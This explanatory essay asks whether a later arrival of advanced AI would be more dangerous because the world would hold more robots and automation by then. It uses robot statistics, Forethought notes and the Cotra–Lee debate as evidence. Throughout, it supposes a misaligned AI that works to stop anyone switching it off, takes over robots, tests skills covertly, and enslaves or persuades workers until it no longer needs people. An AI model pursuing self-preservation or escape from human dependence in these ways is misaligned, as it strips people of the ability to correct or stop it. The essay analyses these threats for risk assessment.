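# How a more automated world would change the risk from advanced AI

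## The argument and the terms it uses

Some people argue that advanced AI would be more dangerous if it arrived later rather than soon. They say the world would by then already have the robots, automated factories, networked infrastructure and decisions delegated to machines through which a harmful AI, or a person using AI to do harm, could act.

This argument conflicts with the view of many people who work on AI risk, who think extra years help because researchers and governments can use them to prepare. Both views could be partly right, since the same ten years could produce better safeguards and many more ways for AI to cause harm. Which of the two grows faster depends as much on power grids, armies and factories as on AI. People who debate this question often use the same words for different things, so this section defines its terms first.

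### Terms

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all mental work. Such a system could, for example, draft a merger contract, design a circuit board and read a chest scan as well as people who do those jobs for a living. The definition doesn't cover physical work, so an AI could meet it without being able to fold a shirt. Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a slightly higher and vaguer standard. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far beyond human ability.

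The arrival date is the year advanced AI first exists. If a laboratory builds it in 2035 and most firms take it up in 2040, the arrival date is 2035. "Longer timelines" means a later arrival date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares early and late arrival but uses the year AI fully automates AI research and development as its marker. Its three cases are the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. An AI could in principle do all of that research while still lagging at law or medicine, so the two dates may differ, though probably not by much.

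An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might train an AI to answer customers, and the AI might instead work to stop anyone from switching it off. An AI system is misused if it does what its user wants and the user wants serious harm or illegitimate power. A general who has an AI plan his coup is misusing it, though the system may be working as its makers designed it. OpenAI warns that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence.

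Takeover means that an AI, or a small group using one, gains control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. An AI that blacks out a city for a week has done serious damage, but it has not taken over, because engineers can restore the power. A junta has taken over if it runs its police, army and ministries through AI, so that no strike, election or mutiny could dislodge it. Forethought's researchers treat AI takeover as one danger and count separately the case in which fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, so their verdict on "takeover" covers only the first. They think AI takeover is probably less likely the later advanced AI arrives. Their rough estimates make extreme concentration of power least likely for arrival in 2035, and about as likely for 2045 as for 2027.

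A lever is anything through which an AI can change the world without a person choosing to carry out the step. Examples include a warehouse robot that takes its orders over a network, the software that controls a water pump, and a purchasing system that pays invoices below a set limit without anyone's signature. A technician whom an AI talks into opening a valve is not a lever, because he could have refused. The automation already in place consists of the machines, networks and delegated authority that exist on the arrival date, before advanced AI adds any.

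Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff is fast if AI goes from matching a good engineer to outclassing every engineering firm on Earth in three months, and slow if that takes fifteen years. The date advanced AI arrives matters less to the argument when takeoff is slow. If advanced AI arrived in 2028 but needed fifteen years to move far ahead of people, companies would keep building robots in the meantime, and the world would already be heavily automated by the time the most capable systems existed.

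### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true.

1. A world in which advanced AI arrives later is more automated when it arrives. This is false if robots and automated systems spread so slowly that the extra years add little, or if they spread widely only once advanced AI exists to design and run them.
2. Automation reduces how much an AI needs people. This is false if the machines themselves soon stop without human technicians, suppliers and operators, so that an AI which lost human cooperation would lose its robots as well.
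3. An AI that needs people less is likelier to succeed in a harmful attempt. This is false if a capable AI could get all the help it wanted by hiring, persuading or deceiving people, or could quickly build whatever machines it lacked.
4. Improved defences do not cancel the effect. This is false if the extra years bring better security, better monitoring and better methods of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) that together remove at least as much danger as the added levers create.

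The first three premises form a chain, so the argument fails if any one of them is false. Together they establish at most that more automation means more danger, other things equal. The fourth compares the size of that effect with others, so a person could accept the first three and still think that later is safer.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise, as an example with invented numbers shows. The chance of a takeover is the chance that someone or something attempts one, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose that with early arrival, the chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance of success is 20%, which gives a 2% chance of takeover. With late arrival, automation doubles the chance of success to 40%, so if nothing else changes, the risk doubles to 4%. But if the extra years of alignment research also halve the chance of an attempt to 5%, the risk is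 2%, the same as with early arrival. So the first three premises could be right, and automation could greatly increase the chance of success, without the conclusion following. The defences in the fourth premise therefore have to include whatever makes an attempt less likely, as well as whatever stops one.

Automation may also make an attempt more likely. An AI that depends on people for its electricity and repairs, and that would lose a physical contest if they caught it, has a good reason not to try. That reason weakens if the AI has robots. This argument applies to an AI that weighs its prospects before acting, and has less force for one that does not care whether it survives.

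### Who has made the argument

People have made this argument in a few lines each, mostly in comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk.

By June 2023 two contributors had posted *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt to make the best case for a view that neither of them fully believed. They conceded that, in the abstract, a late arrival with a slow takeoff is better than an early arrival with an equally slow one, since people get the same time during takeoff and more time before it. A reader replied that there was a case for short timelines being safer because there would be "less AI integration in society, no robots in every home, military etc." The reader made this point in one sentence, in a list of points about other matters, and did not develop it. But it challenges the concession, which assumed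 that the extra years before takeoff added no risk. If homes and armies fill with machines that an AI could direct during those years, a late arrival is not necessarily better.

A commenter gave a fuller version in a discussion of whether an AI could kill everyone with a single secret plan. The commenter agreed that such a plan was unlikely to work but argued that people might make the task much easier. If a country at war had already put AI in charge of its armed drones and of keeping its factories at full output, the AI would need far less ingenuity to take over. The commenter had therefore grown doubtful about pausing AI development and preferred to face superintelligence before the world became that automated.

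The commenter supported this by comparing two futures. In one, people learn within a year or two how to get the most out of existing computers, and the hardware does not improve. In the other, the same learning takes five to ten years, and a sudden jump in ability then happens in a world with better chips, widespread robots and perhaps a war between autonomous weapons. The commenter leaned towards the first. The comparison is the clearest statement of the argument about arrival dates, but the later world has more spare computing power and a more abrupt jump as well as more robots, so someone who shared the preference might be responding to the jump alone.

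Other remarks support parts of the argument without drawing its conclusion. One concerns the second premise. Some people reason that an AI could not kill everyone without destroying itself, because the power grid would fail. A LessWrong contributor answered that each day of further automation before AGI, and each new solar panel, makes this reassurance less true, since AIs would need only one working site to rebuild from. This supports the idea that delay erodes human leverage, but the contributor was arguing about whether AIs would depend on people at all, and did not say that an early arrival of AGI would be better.

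Another contributor offered a reassurance that supports the same point. This person expected the first AIs slightly smarter than people to be fairly safe, because they would have no bodies and people could unplug them. The contributor also expected at least a few years to pass before factories turned out large numbers of dexterous robots, which would let researchers test very capable systems without much fear that they would strike back. If the robots come first, researchers won't have those years and the reassurance no longer holds. Critics in the same thread objected to the third premise. They doubted that a lack of robots was the obstacle, because an AI able to persuade or pay people could have very large effects through them.

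*Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, also on LessWrong, asks the question directly, imagining trillions of general-purpose robots working in factories and homes before AGI exists. It suggests that these robots might give a hostile superintelligence ready-made bodies to act through and make it easier to secure the data centres and other physical infrastructure on which AI runs. It also raises the possibility that a superintelligence might have so many other routes to power that robots would add almost nothing. The post reports that a search turned up "scarcely anything" on how large the extra risk would be. Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, had argued that AI could take over without general-purpose robots, but the discussions it found did not address how much more likely takeover would become if the robots were already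 in place.

Forethought's careful comparison of earlier and later arrival dates for superintelligence leaves out how a more automated world would change the risk. Forethought lists several drawbacks of waiting, including more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and great-power war before superintelligence arrives, and a greater chance that China leads. Its researchers also consider the spread of AI through the economy and weakly expect the effect to be good, but their examples are government decision-making, misinformation and biological weapons. They don't include robots and automated factories among the dangers. They judge that later arrival probably lowers the risk of AI takeover. That might still be true if they accounted for automation, but nobody at Forethought has tested it.

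The argument from automation is also separate from the best-known case for short timelines, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman makes in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman argues that short timelines make coordination among developers easier and leave a smaller "compute overhang", the stock of spare computing power that a new AI could suddenly put to use. His case depends on his view that an earlier arrival probably means a slower takeoff. Forethought expects a later arrival to mean a slower takeoff, because if progress is hard it will be slow both before and after the arrival date. The argument from automation doesn't depend on either view, since the number of robots could grow while the supply of chips stayed the same, or the reverse.

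The two arguments do share a weakness as advice, because speeding up AI is not the only way to reduce the danger each describes. Someone who fears a stock of spare chips can hurry AI along, but can also build fewer chips. A critic made this kind of point against Altman by February 2024, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, after he had begun to pursue a large expansion of chip supply. Someone who fears a world full of robots has a similar choice. The four premises, if true, give a reason to want less automation in place on the arrival date. Bringing that date forward would achieve this, but so would keeping weapons, factories and power stations out of software's sole control, which does not use up any of the time that alignment researchers want.

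## How automated the world would be at different arrival dates

If advanced AI arrived later, the world would almost certainly have more machines by then. Factories have added robots for decades, and the industry expects this to continue. It is less clear how many more machines there would be and what they could do. The first premise would matter little if eight extra years brought only some more welding arms.

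### Three arrival dates

According to Forethought, if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, the world will look much as it does today, and governments and industries other than software will make fairly limited use of AI. By the end of 2035, AI at least as good as today's will have had about a decade to spread, and officials, companies and ordinary people will have grown used to it. By 2045, such AI will probably have been part of the economy and daily life for some time. Forethought does not estimate how many robots there would be at any of the three dates.

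The 2027 case is now a mainstream forecast among people who study AI timelines closely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates in November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, which is close to Forethought's marker. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the member of the group who expected these systems soonest gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the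 AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

If they are right, advanced AI will arrive around December 2027, and today's robots are a good guide to how automated the world would be then.

### The machines that exist now

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. Its September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the number in the world's factories at 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots that year, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, so they must have retired nearly 200,000 old ones.

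China installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total. Its increase of almost 60,000 made up nearly all the world's growth, so other countries combined installed about as many as in 2024. Installations rose by 12% in the United States, to almost 38,500, and by 15% in India, to almost 10,500, but fell by 19% in Japan. They also fell by 11% in the European Union, as Popa reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

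Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to lead in AI if advanced AI arrives in 2045. A late arrival would therefore be more likely than an early one to happen in China, which has the most factory robots.

Sales of service robots, which work outside manufacturing, are growing faster than sales of factory robots. IFR reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. About 117,500 of these moved goods, mostly in warehouses and on delivery routes, according to the fuller text of IFR's release in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Robots that guide visitors or provide information came next, followed by cleaning robots. These counts exclude military drones.

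Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can use the same doors, stairs and tools, are much rarer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. Two market research firms published figures for 2025. Counterpoint Research reported 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipments.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ much more for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide total above 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also lists a lower worldwide estimate of 19,100 and a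 Chinese alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped more than 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that another Chinese industry body put Chinese shipments above 40,000.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a humanoid. The IFR counts only those taller than 140 cm and meant for commercial work, and puts 2025 sales at about 7,000, less than half of Counterpoint's figure. Growth is very fast by either definition. Counterpoint's latest count, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), is more than 16,000 for the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in the whole of 2025. This brings the total for the first nine months of 2026 to more than 38,000.

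Factories that run with few or no workers are harder to count, because the usual statistic is an average. IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* gives 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in Western Europe in 2024, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. Even Western Europe has only about one robot for every 37 workers. Some plants are far above the average, and a few need people only to move items between machines, but the typical factory still has many workers.

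### What a counted robot can do

Most of the five million robots are arms fixed in one place, so they would not give a hostile AI a ready-made workforce. The IFR uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", and a typical one stands on a factory floor and welds, paints, or moves parts between machines. An AI that gained control of a welding arm in a car plant could stop production, ruin some cars or injure someone standing too close, but it could not send the arm to guard a data centre or repair a power line.

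The arms are also concentrated in a few industries. Electronics, car-making and metalworking took 254,000 of the 354,000 robots that China installed in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The arms would be useful to an AI trying to make electronics, vehicles or machinery, if it had people or other robots to supply and maintain the lines, but close to useless for most other purposes.

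Robot arms are reprogrammable, so one that welds doors this year can stack boxes next year if someone changes its program and swaps its welding tool for a gripper. The IFR expects programming to get easier and cheaper, partly because of AI. Arms should therefore be more adaptable in later years, though they will still stand in one place.

Humanoids could in principle do much more, since they can walk to the work, but so far most are used outside factories and warehouses. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. About 19% went to work as guides or in services such as shops, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That is about 4,000 humanoids for factories and warehouses in six months, compared with the roughly 300,000 industrial robots that factories would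 have installed in that time at the 2025 rate. The IFR says most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely.

If a skilled person can operate a robot over a network, an AI with the same skill and access could do so too. The robot might therefore become useful to an AI as soon as a good enough AI existed, without any change to its hardware. This is one reason the number of robots matters when advanced AI arrives, even if most of them are not very useful before then.

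### From 2027 to 2045

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how quickly robots and factories could multiply, reports that the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. If that pace continued from the end of 2027, the stock would be about 2.5 times as large by the end of 2035 (one and a third doublings) and 8 times as large by the end of 2045 (three doublings).

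Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference over 18 years. The table assumes about 6 million industrial robots at the end of 2027, which is 5 million plus two years of 9% growth.

| Growth per year | Time to double | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 1.5 times 2027 (9 million) | 2.4 times (14 million) |
| 9% | 8 years | 2 times (12 million) | 4.7 times (28 million) |
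| 12% | 6 years | 2.5 times (15 million) | 8 times (48 million) |
| 26% | 3 years | 6.3 times (38 million) | 64 times (380 million) |

The six-year doubling already looks a little fast. The IFR says the stock more than doubled in the seven years to 2025, and it grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years. The IFR also forecasts that installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. Over the long run, the stock cannot grow at a faster rate than installations. If the forecast held and installations kept growing at that rate after 2029, the world would have somewhat less than twice as many industrial robots in 2035 as in 2027, and three to four times as many in 2045.

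Growth could also be slower. The growth has been in China, where the IFR expects the market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029. If China's market grew by only 5% a year and other countries' markets grew no faster, the world would be closer to the first row of the table.

The growth rate in the last row would require a change, such as much cheaper robots, AI that made them easier to set up, or robots that built other robots. Sales of professional service robots grew by 24% in 2025, so such a rate is possible for a few years in a young market, but it would be hard to keep up for 18 years.

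Even in the eightfold case, factories would still employ many people. Eight times Western Europe's 2024 density is about 2,100 robots per 10,000 workers, or roughly one robot for every five people if the workforce stayed the same size. This doesn't account for improvements in the robots themselves. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. At the slow end of that range, robots would be about four times as efficient in 2035 as in 2027, and more than twenty times as efficient in 2045.

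The multiples for humanoids are much larger because the starting number is tiny. Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026. If another 50,000 to 150,000 shipped in 2027, there would be 100,000 to 200,000 humanoids at the end of that year, a few per cent of the number of industrial robots.

After that the possible paths diverge widely. IDC forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, so shipments would almost double every year from their 2025 level. If that happens and growth then drops to 20% a year, factories would have shipped about 5 or 6 million humanoids by the end of 2035 and about 45 million by the end of 2045, though many of the early ones would have worn out. If instead the novelty fades and shipments stay at 50,000 a year, the totals would be about half a million by the end of 2035 and one million by the end of 2045. Nobody has good evidence about which path is closer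 to the truth.

The result for the first premise is mixed. The number of fixed robot arms would very probably grow a few times over between 2027 and 2045, and that growth is fairly predictable. Machines that can move around and do varied work would be far more useful to a harmful AI, but their growth is harder to predict and might be tenfold or several hundredfold.

### How slowly machines spread

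Forecasts for robots have often been too optimistic. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives two examples of machines that worked but still took years to spread.

One is Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel along pavements at about four miles an hour. Lee watched them bring lunch to people at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He doesn't think any major breakthrough was missing, at least in the hardware. He guesses that the robots needed engineering work to become more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunches didn't earn enough to pay for fast growth.

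Lee's other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Ten years before the conversation, its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people found it very hard to predict from this when it would reach 99.99%. Lee says the technology now basically works, but Waymo still needs years to build cars and win regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless.

Lee applies the same reasoning to humanoids. He thinks today's models lack good enough hands and wear out too quickly, and that once someone has a prototype with all the abilities expected of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. Cotra asks whether we should simply extrapolate if production of good humanoids doubled every year, as it has at times for other technologies. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production has started, but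 says that durability is a separate problem, and that no business will buy many robots if an elbow motor fails after a week and the whole machine has to go back to the factory.

Humanoid shipments are now growing faster than in Cotra's hypothetical. But these robots mostly dance, give tours and collect data, so the growth is the start of the trend she has in mind only if they are early versions of useful workers rather than a separate product.

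Lee's examples weaken the case that the world of 2035 would be full of capable robots. He estimates that even a complete prototype in 2030 would not lead to 100 million humanoids until between 2040 and 2050. The arrival date still matters. If useful machines take 10 or 20 years to spread, AI arriving in 2027 would come at the start of that process and AI arriving in 2045 at its end. The slower the spread, the fewer machines a hostile AI that arrived early could use.

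This holds only for machines that people buy and install in the ordinary way. A very capable AI might speed the process up, which would make the automation already in place less important.

### Whether robots would advance without frontier AI

The projections so far assume that robots keep improving during the extra years. But whatever delays advanced AI might also hold back robots. The delay could happen because governments agree to pause work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, because research proves harder than people expect, or because investors lose patience and withdraw their money.

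In an online discussion of whether to slow AI down, two people argued about the effect of a pause. One expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027. This person thought today's AI was already intelligent enough for a fair amount of manual work, and that the remaining problems were ordinary engineering: choosing which designs to mass-produce, teaching the robots particular jobs, and perhaps making chips that use less energy.

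The other was fairly confident that this would not happen, with or without a pause. To make the claim more exact, they restated it as robots fully taking over, by the start of 2030, at least 10% of the physical tasks that American workers did entirely by hand at the start of 2026. They rejected that version but allowed that a weaker one might be true. They also pointed out that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need, so a pause would slow robots too, though not as much as chatbots.

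The robot counts support the doubter's view of the 2030 date. Ten per cent of manual labour in the United States alone is the work of several million people, and IDC's forecast implies only about a million humanoids shipped worldwide by the end of 2030, many of them for uses other than labour. Specialised machines would add to that, but to reach 10% they would have to spread far faster than Starship's robots did. However, the first premise requires only that robots keep advancing during a pause, not that they do anything like 10% of manual labour by 2030. The two people disagreed less on that point than it seemed, since both expected some progress to continue.

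The optimist also remarked that while general AI improves quickly, it may be sensible for robot makers to wait a year or two before committing to a design, because the AI of 2028 will probably learn new jobs faster. If companies think this way, a pause in AI development would remove a reason to wait, and some might start mass production sooner.

The research group Epoch AI found that the largest AI models for robotic manipulation (grasping and moving objects) train on roughly 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites this finding in a call for robotics research and says that the main constraint at present appears to be data. Text for training a chatbot is easy to collect in bulk, but there is no comparable store of recordings of, for example, how much force a hand needs to lift an egg.

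A pause that capped the largest training runs would barely affect robot makers, who could scale up their own runs about a hundredfold before reaching today's frontier. But if a pause made chips scarce, it would raise their costs, especially for companies that generate training data in simulation, which takes a lot of computing.

The shortage of training data also makes time more important, because robots collect data by working. Each year of use should make the next generation better, whether or not general AI is improving. Several humanoid makers already sell robots for collecting data, and Counterpoint describes shops, including unstaffed pharmacies, as important places to gather it. Coefficient Giving thinks the shortage could ease quickly as more robots go to work and simulations improve.

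Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the robots' bodies or their "brains" are the bigger obstacle. Cotra leans towards the brains. If she is right, robots might stay clumsy while frontier AI stood still, then become useful all at once when advanced AI arrived to control them. The danger would depend on how many bodies people had built by then, and companies don't buy many robots that work badly. Lee thinks the bodies are not good enough. In that case, better AI alone would not help much, and the years of work on hands, motors and batteries would continue during a pause, leaving more for an AI to use afterwards.

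A collapse in investment would probably have more uneven effects than a pause. Forethought mentions a brief "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest dry up, as one way the world might reach 2035 without fully automated AI research. Demand for factory arms would probably hold up fairly well. Their number doubled between 2018 and 2025, a period mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the IFR attributes much of the future demand to ageing populations and labour shortages. Humanoids are more exposed, because most buyers still want them for shows and research, and investors fund their development in large part because of hopes about AI. A world that reached 2035 after a long AI winter might have twice as many factory arms as in 2027 and not many more humanoids.

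## Whether AI would still need people

Every AI system in use today runs on machines that people build, power and repair. The second premise of the argument is that automation weakens this dependence on people. A large number of robots would not be enough to do that, because a power station where machines do 99% of the work still stops if nobody is left to do the other 1%.

### Why dependence is a check

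An AI that kills or alienates the people who run power stations, chip plants and repair crews loses its own electricity and spare parts. As long as people do these jobs, they can also refuse to help it. A grid operator can cut the supply to a data centre, a technician can leave a failed cooling pump unrepaired, and a government that catches an AI stealing money can order its owner to shut it down. Governments can also use force. A LessWrong writer who doubted that intelligence always beats force said an AI would struggle to outthink a missile already on its way to its servers. A reader agreed but took little comfort from this, because force helps only if people catch the AI early enough.

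People also have to decide to switch an AI off. *Un-unpluggability*, a LessWrong post, raises the question of who "we" are when people say that we can just unplug it, and how we would agree to do so. It mainly argues that AI systems could gradually acquire several properties that make them hard to switch off, and that enough of any one of them may suffice. One such property is people's dependence on the system. A hospital group that had used an AI for ten years to schedule surgeons and order drugs couldn't stop using it in an afternoon, and its managers would want stronger evidence of danger than they would have wanted in the first month. The check could therefore be weaker if advanced AI arrives later, because it would need fewer people to operate and more of them would depend on AI.

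### From the mine to the data centre

In a January 2026 post, Cotra described the work AIs would have to take over to make more AI chips without people. They would have to mine very pure quartz at specialised sites, turn it into thin silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also need giant buildings to hold the chips and new power stations to run them, and they would have to maintain all of it.

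People still do some of the work at every stage of production. In his debate with Cotra, Lee mentions miners, loggers, and the workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't. Lee assumes machines already do most of the routine work inside chip plants, and that people are there because the machines sometimes break. Whoever fixes a machine has to know that particular machine and be willing to work the night shift.

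Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, asked how anyone could separate the chips and power that AI uses from the rest of the economy. A chip plant depends on thousands of parts from other firms, and automating the maker of one small valve may not earn anyone much money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. She compares this with chatbots, which learned to write code, essays and history answers at around the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of text instead of running a separate project for each skill. If physical work goes the same way, people will keep the obscure jobs for a long time and then lose them almost all at once, so AI's dependence on people could fall suddenly.

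How long an AI could last without these workers depends on what breaks first. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on, lasts about five to seven years. If every chip plant stopped tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would fail over several years. If the stock had been doubling every year, half the chips would be less than a year old and would last at least four more years. Cotra adds that AIs could make smaller or more efficient versions of themselves, and a version that needs half the computing power lets the same number of copies run on half the chips. Electricity would be a more urgent problem. People run the power plants and replace the parts that wear out, and a data centre whose transformer burns out shuts down that day unless it has a backup.

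### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI, a term she tries to avoid. She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to find new mines and sources of power as the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

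An AI could have all the necessary skills and still not meet the definition. If companies kept paying people to maintain power stations that an AI could have maintained, the grid might fail without those workers before the AI could build the robots it needed. But Cotra thinks companies will race to automate their own part of AI production as soon as AI can do the work, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that work itself.

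In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She means that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries. Besides robots, she considers tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which might come from laboratory work directed by superintelligent systems. She finds it hard to put a very low probability on that.

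Lee thinks self-sufficient AI could plausibly arrive in 20 years at the earliest. In the debate with Cotra, he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. His median is 50 years, or about 2076. He would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mainly about robots and practical know-how.

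Dexterity is one of his reasons. The human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and moves very precisely. As Lee understands it, dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the grip needs exactly the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids will make economic and technical sense only if they can handle objects as well as people do, and he says the people building them agree. Collier recalled Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. Others reply that robots can use different senses, as driverless cars use radar and lasers as well as cameras. Cotra asks whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, and hands should get cheaper as companies make more of them.

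Robots also wear out. Lee describes the kind of prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years, and a cut finger heals by itself. He suggests that the human body may be as hard to copy in steel and plastic as a bird is. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

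AI might also need people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AI may be good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If chips last five to seven years, an AI left without people would have to learn several times faster than Lee thinks people could.

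The second premise depends most on which jobs companies choose to automate. Lee notes that a simpler robot is usually cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair than a humanoid, and can do 90% of a task if a person puts the box of parts next to it. He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Each decision would make sense for the company, but the AI would still need people. If he is right, the fixed arms that make up most of today's robots would do little to free an AI from human help, even if there were eight times as many by 2045.

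Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, since people could redesign machines to suit clumsy hands, for example by giving them bigger knobs. The recent surge in humanoid shipments is only weak evidence against his view, because few of the robots are doing the work that he expects people to keep.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

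Dependence on people might stop being much of a check on an AI once it needs only a few of them. Cotra asked Lee about a milestone weaker than full independence, in which a thousand unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work while an AI tells them what to do. She was imagining millions of robots and only thousands of people.

Lee agreed that a version of this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people put up with it, which he hopes they wouldn't. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the remaining jobs are spread all over the world. He was unsure of the number, and also said it could be millions or even hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, so they mainly disagree about how far the number can fall.

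If 30 million people now do the work that keeps AI running and machines take over 99% of it, the remaining work would fill only 300,000 full-time jobs, which supports Cotra's position. But a mine or substation that needs a person for ten minutes a day still needs someone nearby, and a post that someone must fill around the clock takes four or five people. The number of people needed would therefore depend more on the number of sites than on the hours of work, and could stay in the millions. Robots that could travel between sites would reduce the number of people much more than better robot arms at each site.

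Cotra thinks the number of people an AI would need matters a great deal, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, the AI could rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen to help it. If one person in 10,000 would willingly work for a hostile AI, it would have about 800,000 helpers worldwide. That is more than enough if it needs a few thousand people but far too few if it needs 30 million. To keep 30 million people at work, the AI would have to keep paying and feeding them, or frighten them all at once, and they would have many chances to strike or sabotage the machines.

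Nobody has yet mapped the whole chain and counted the people it depends on. Cotra wants someone to do this, starting with how automated chip plants and power stations already are, and to track the number over time. Such a count would be the most direct test of the second premise. If the number fell quickly while AI improved slowly, the case that delay is dangerous would be much stronger.

### Whether killing everyone would be suicidal

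Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, has suggested that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that did this in a world like today's would kill the power station operators, chip engineers and everyone else who kept it running, and so destroy itself too. The group uses the term "transformative AI", which is broader than "advanced AI" and refers to systems with very large effects on society.

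One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that such an AI could work out how to do all these jobs itself. The group answers that it might, but it could not be confident without trying, and an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce that risk a lot but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade.

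The AI could then test its skills in advance, but AI Impacts thinks people would detect this much more easily than lying. An AI can't hide a chip plant or a private electricity grid as easily as it can hide what it is thinking.

The AI might instead enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned their jobs. It would have to win over all of them, and they live in many countries and may not share a political outlook. AI Impacts thinks this is much harder than winning over a small group that the AI chose.

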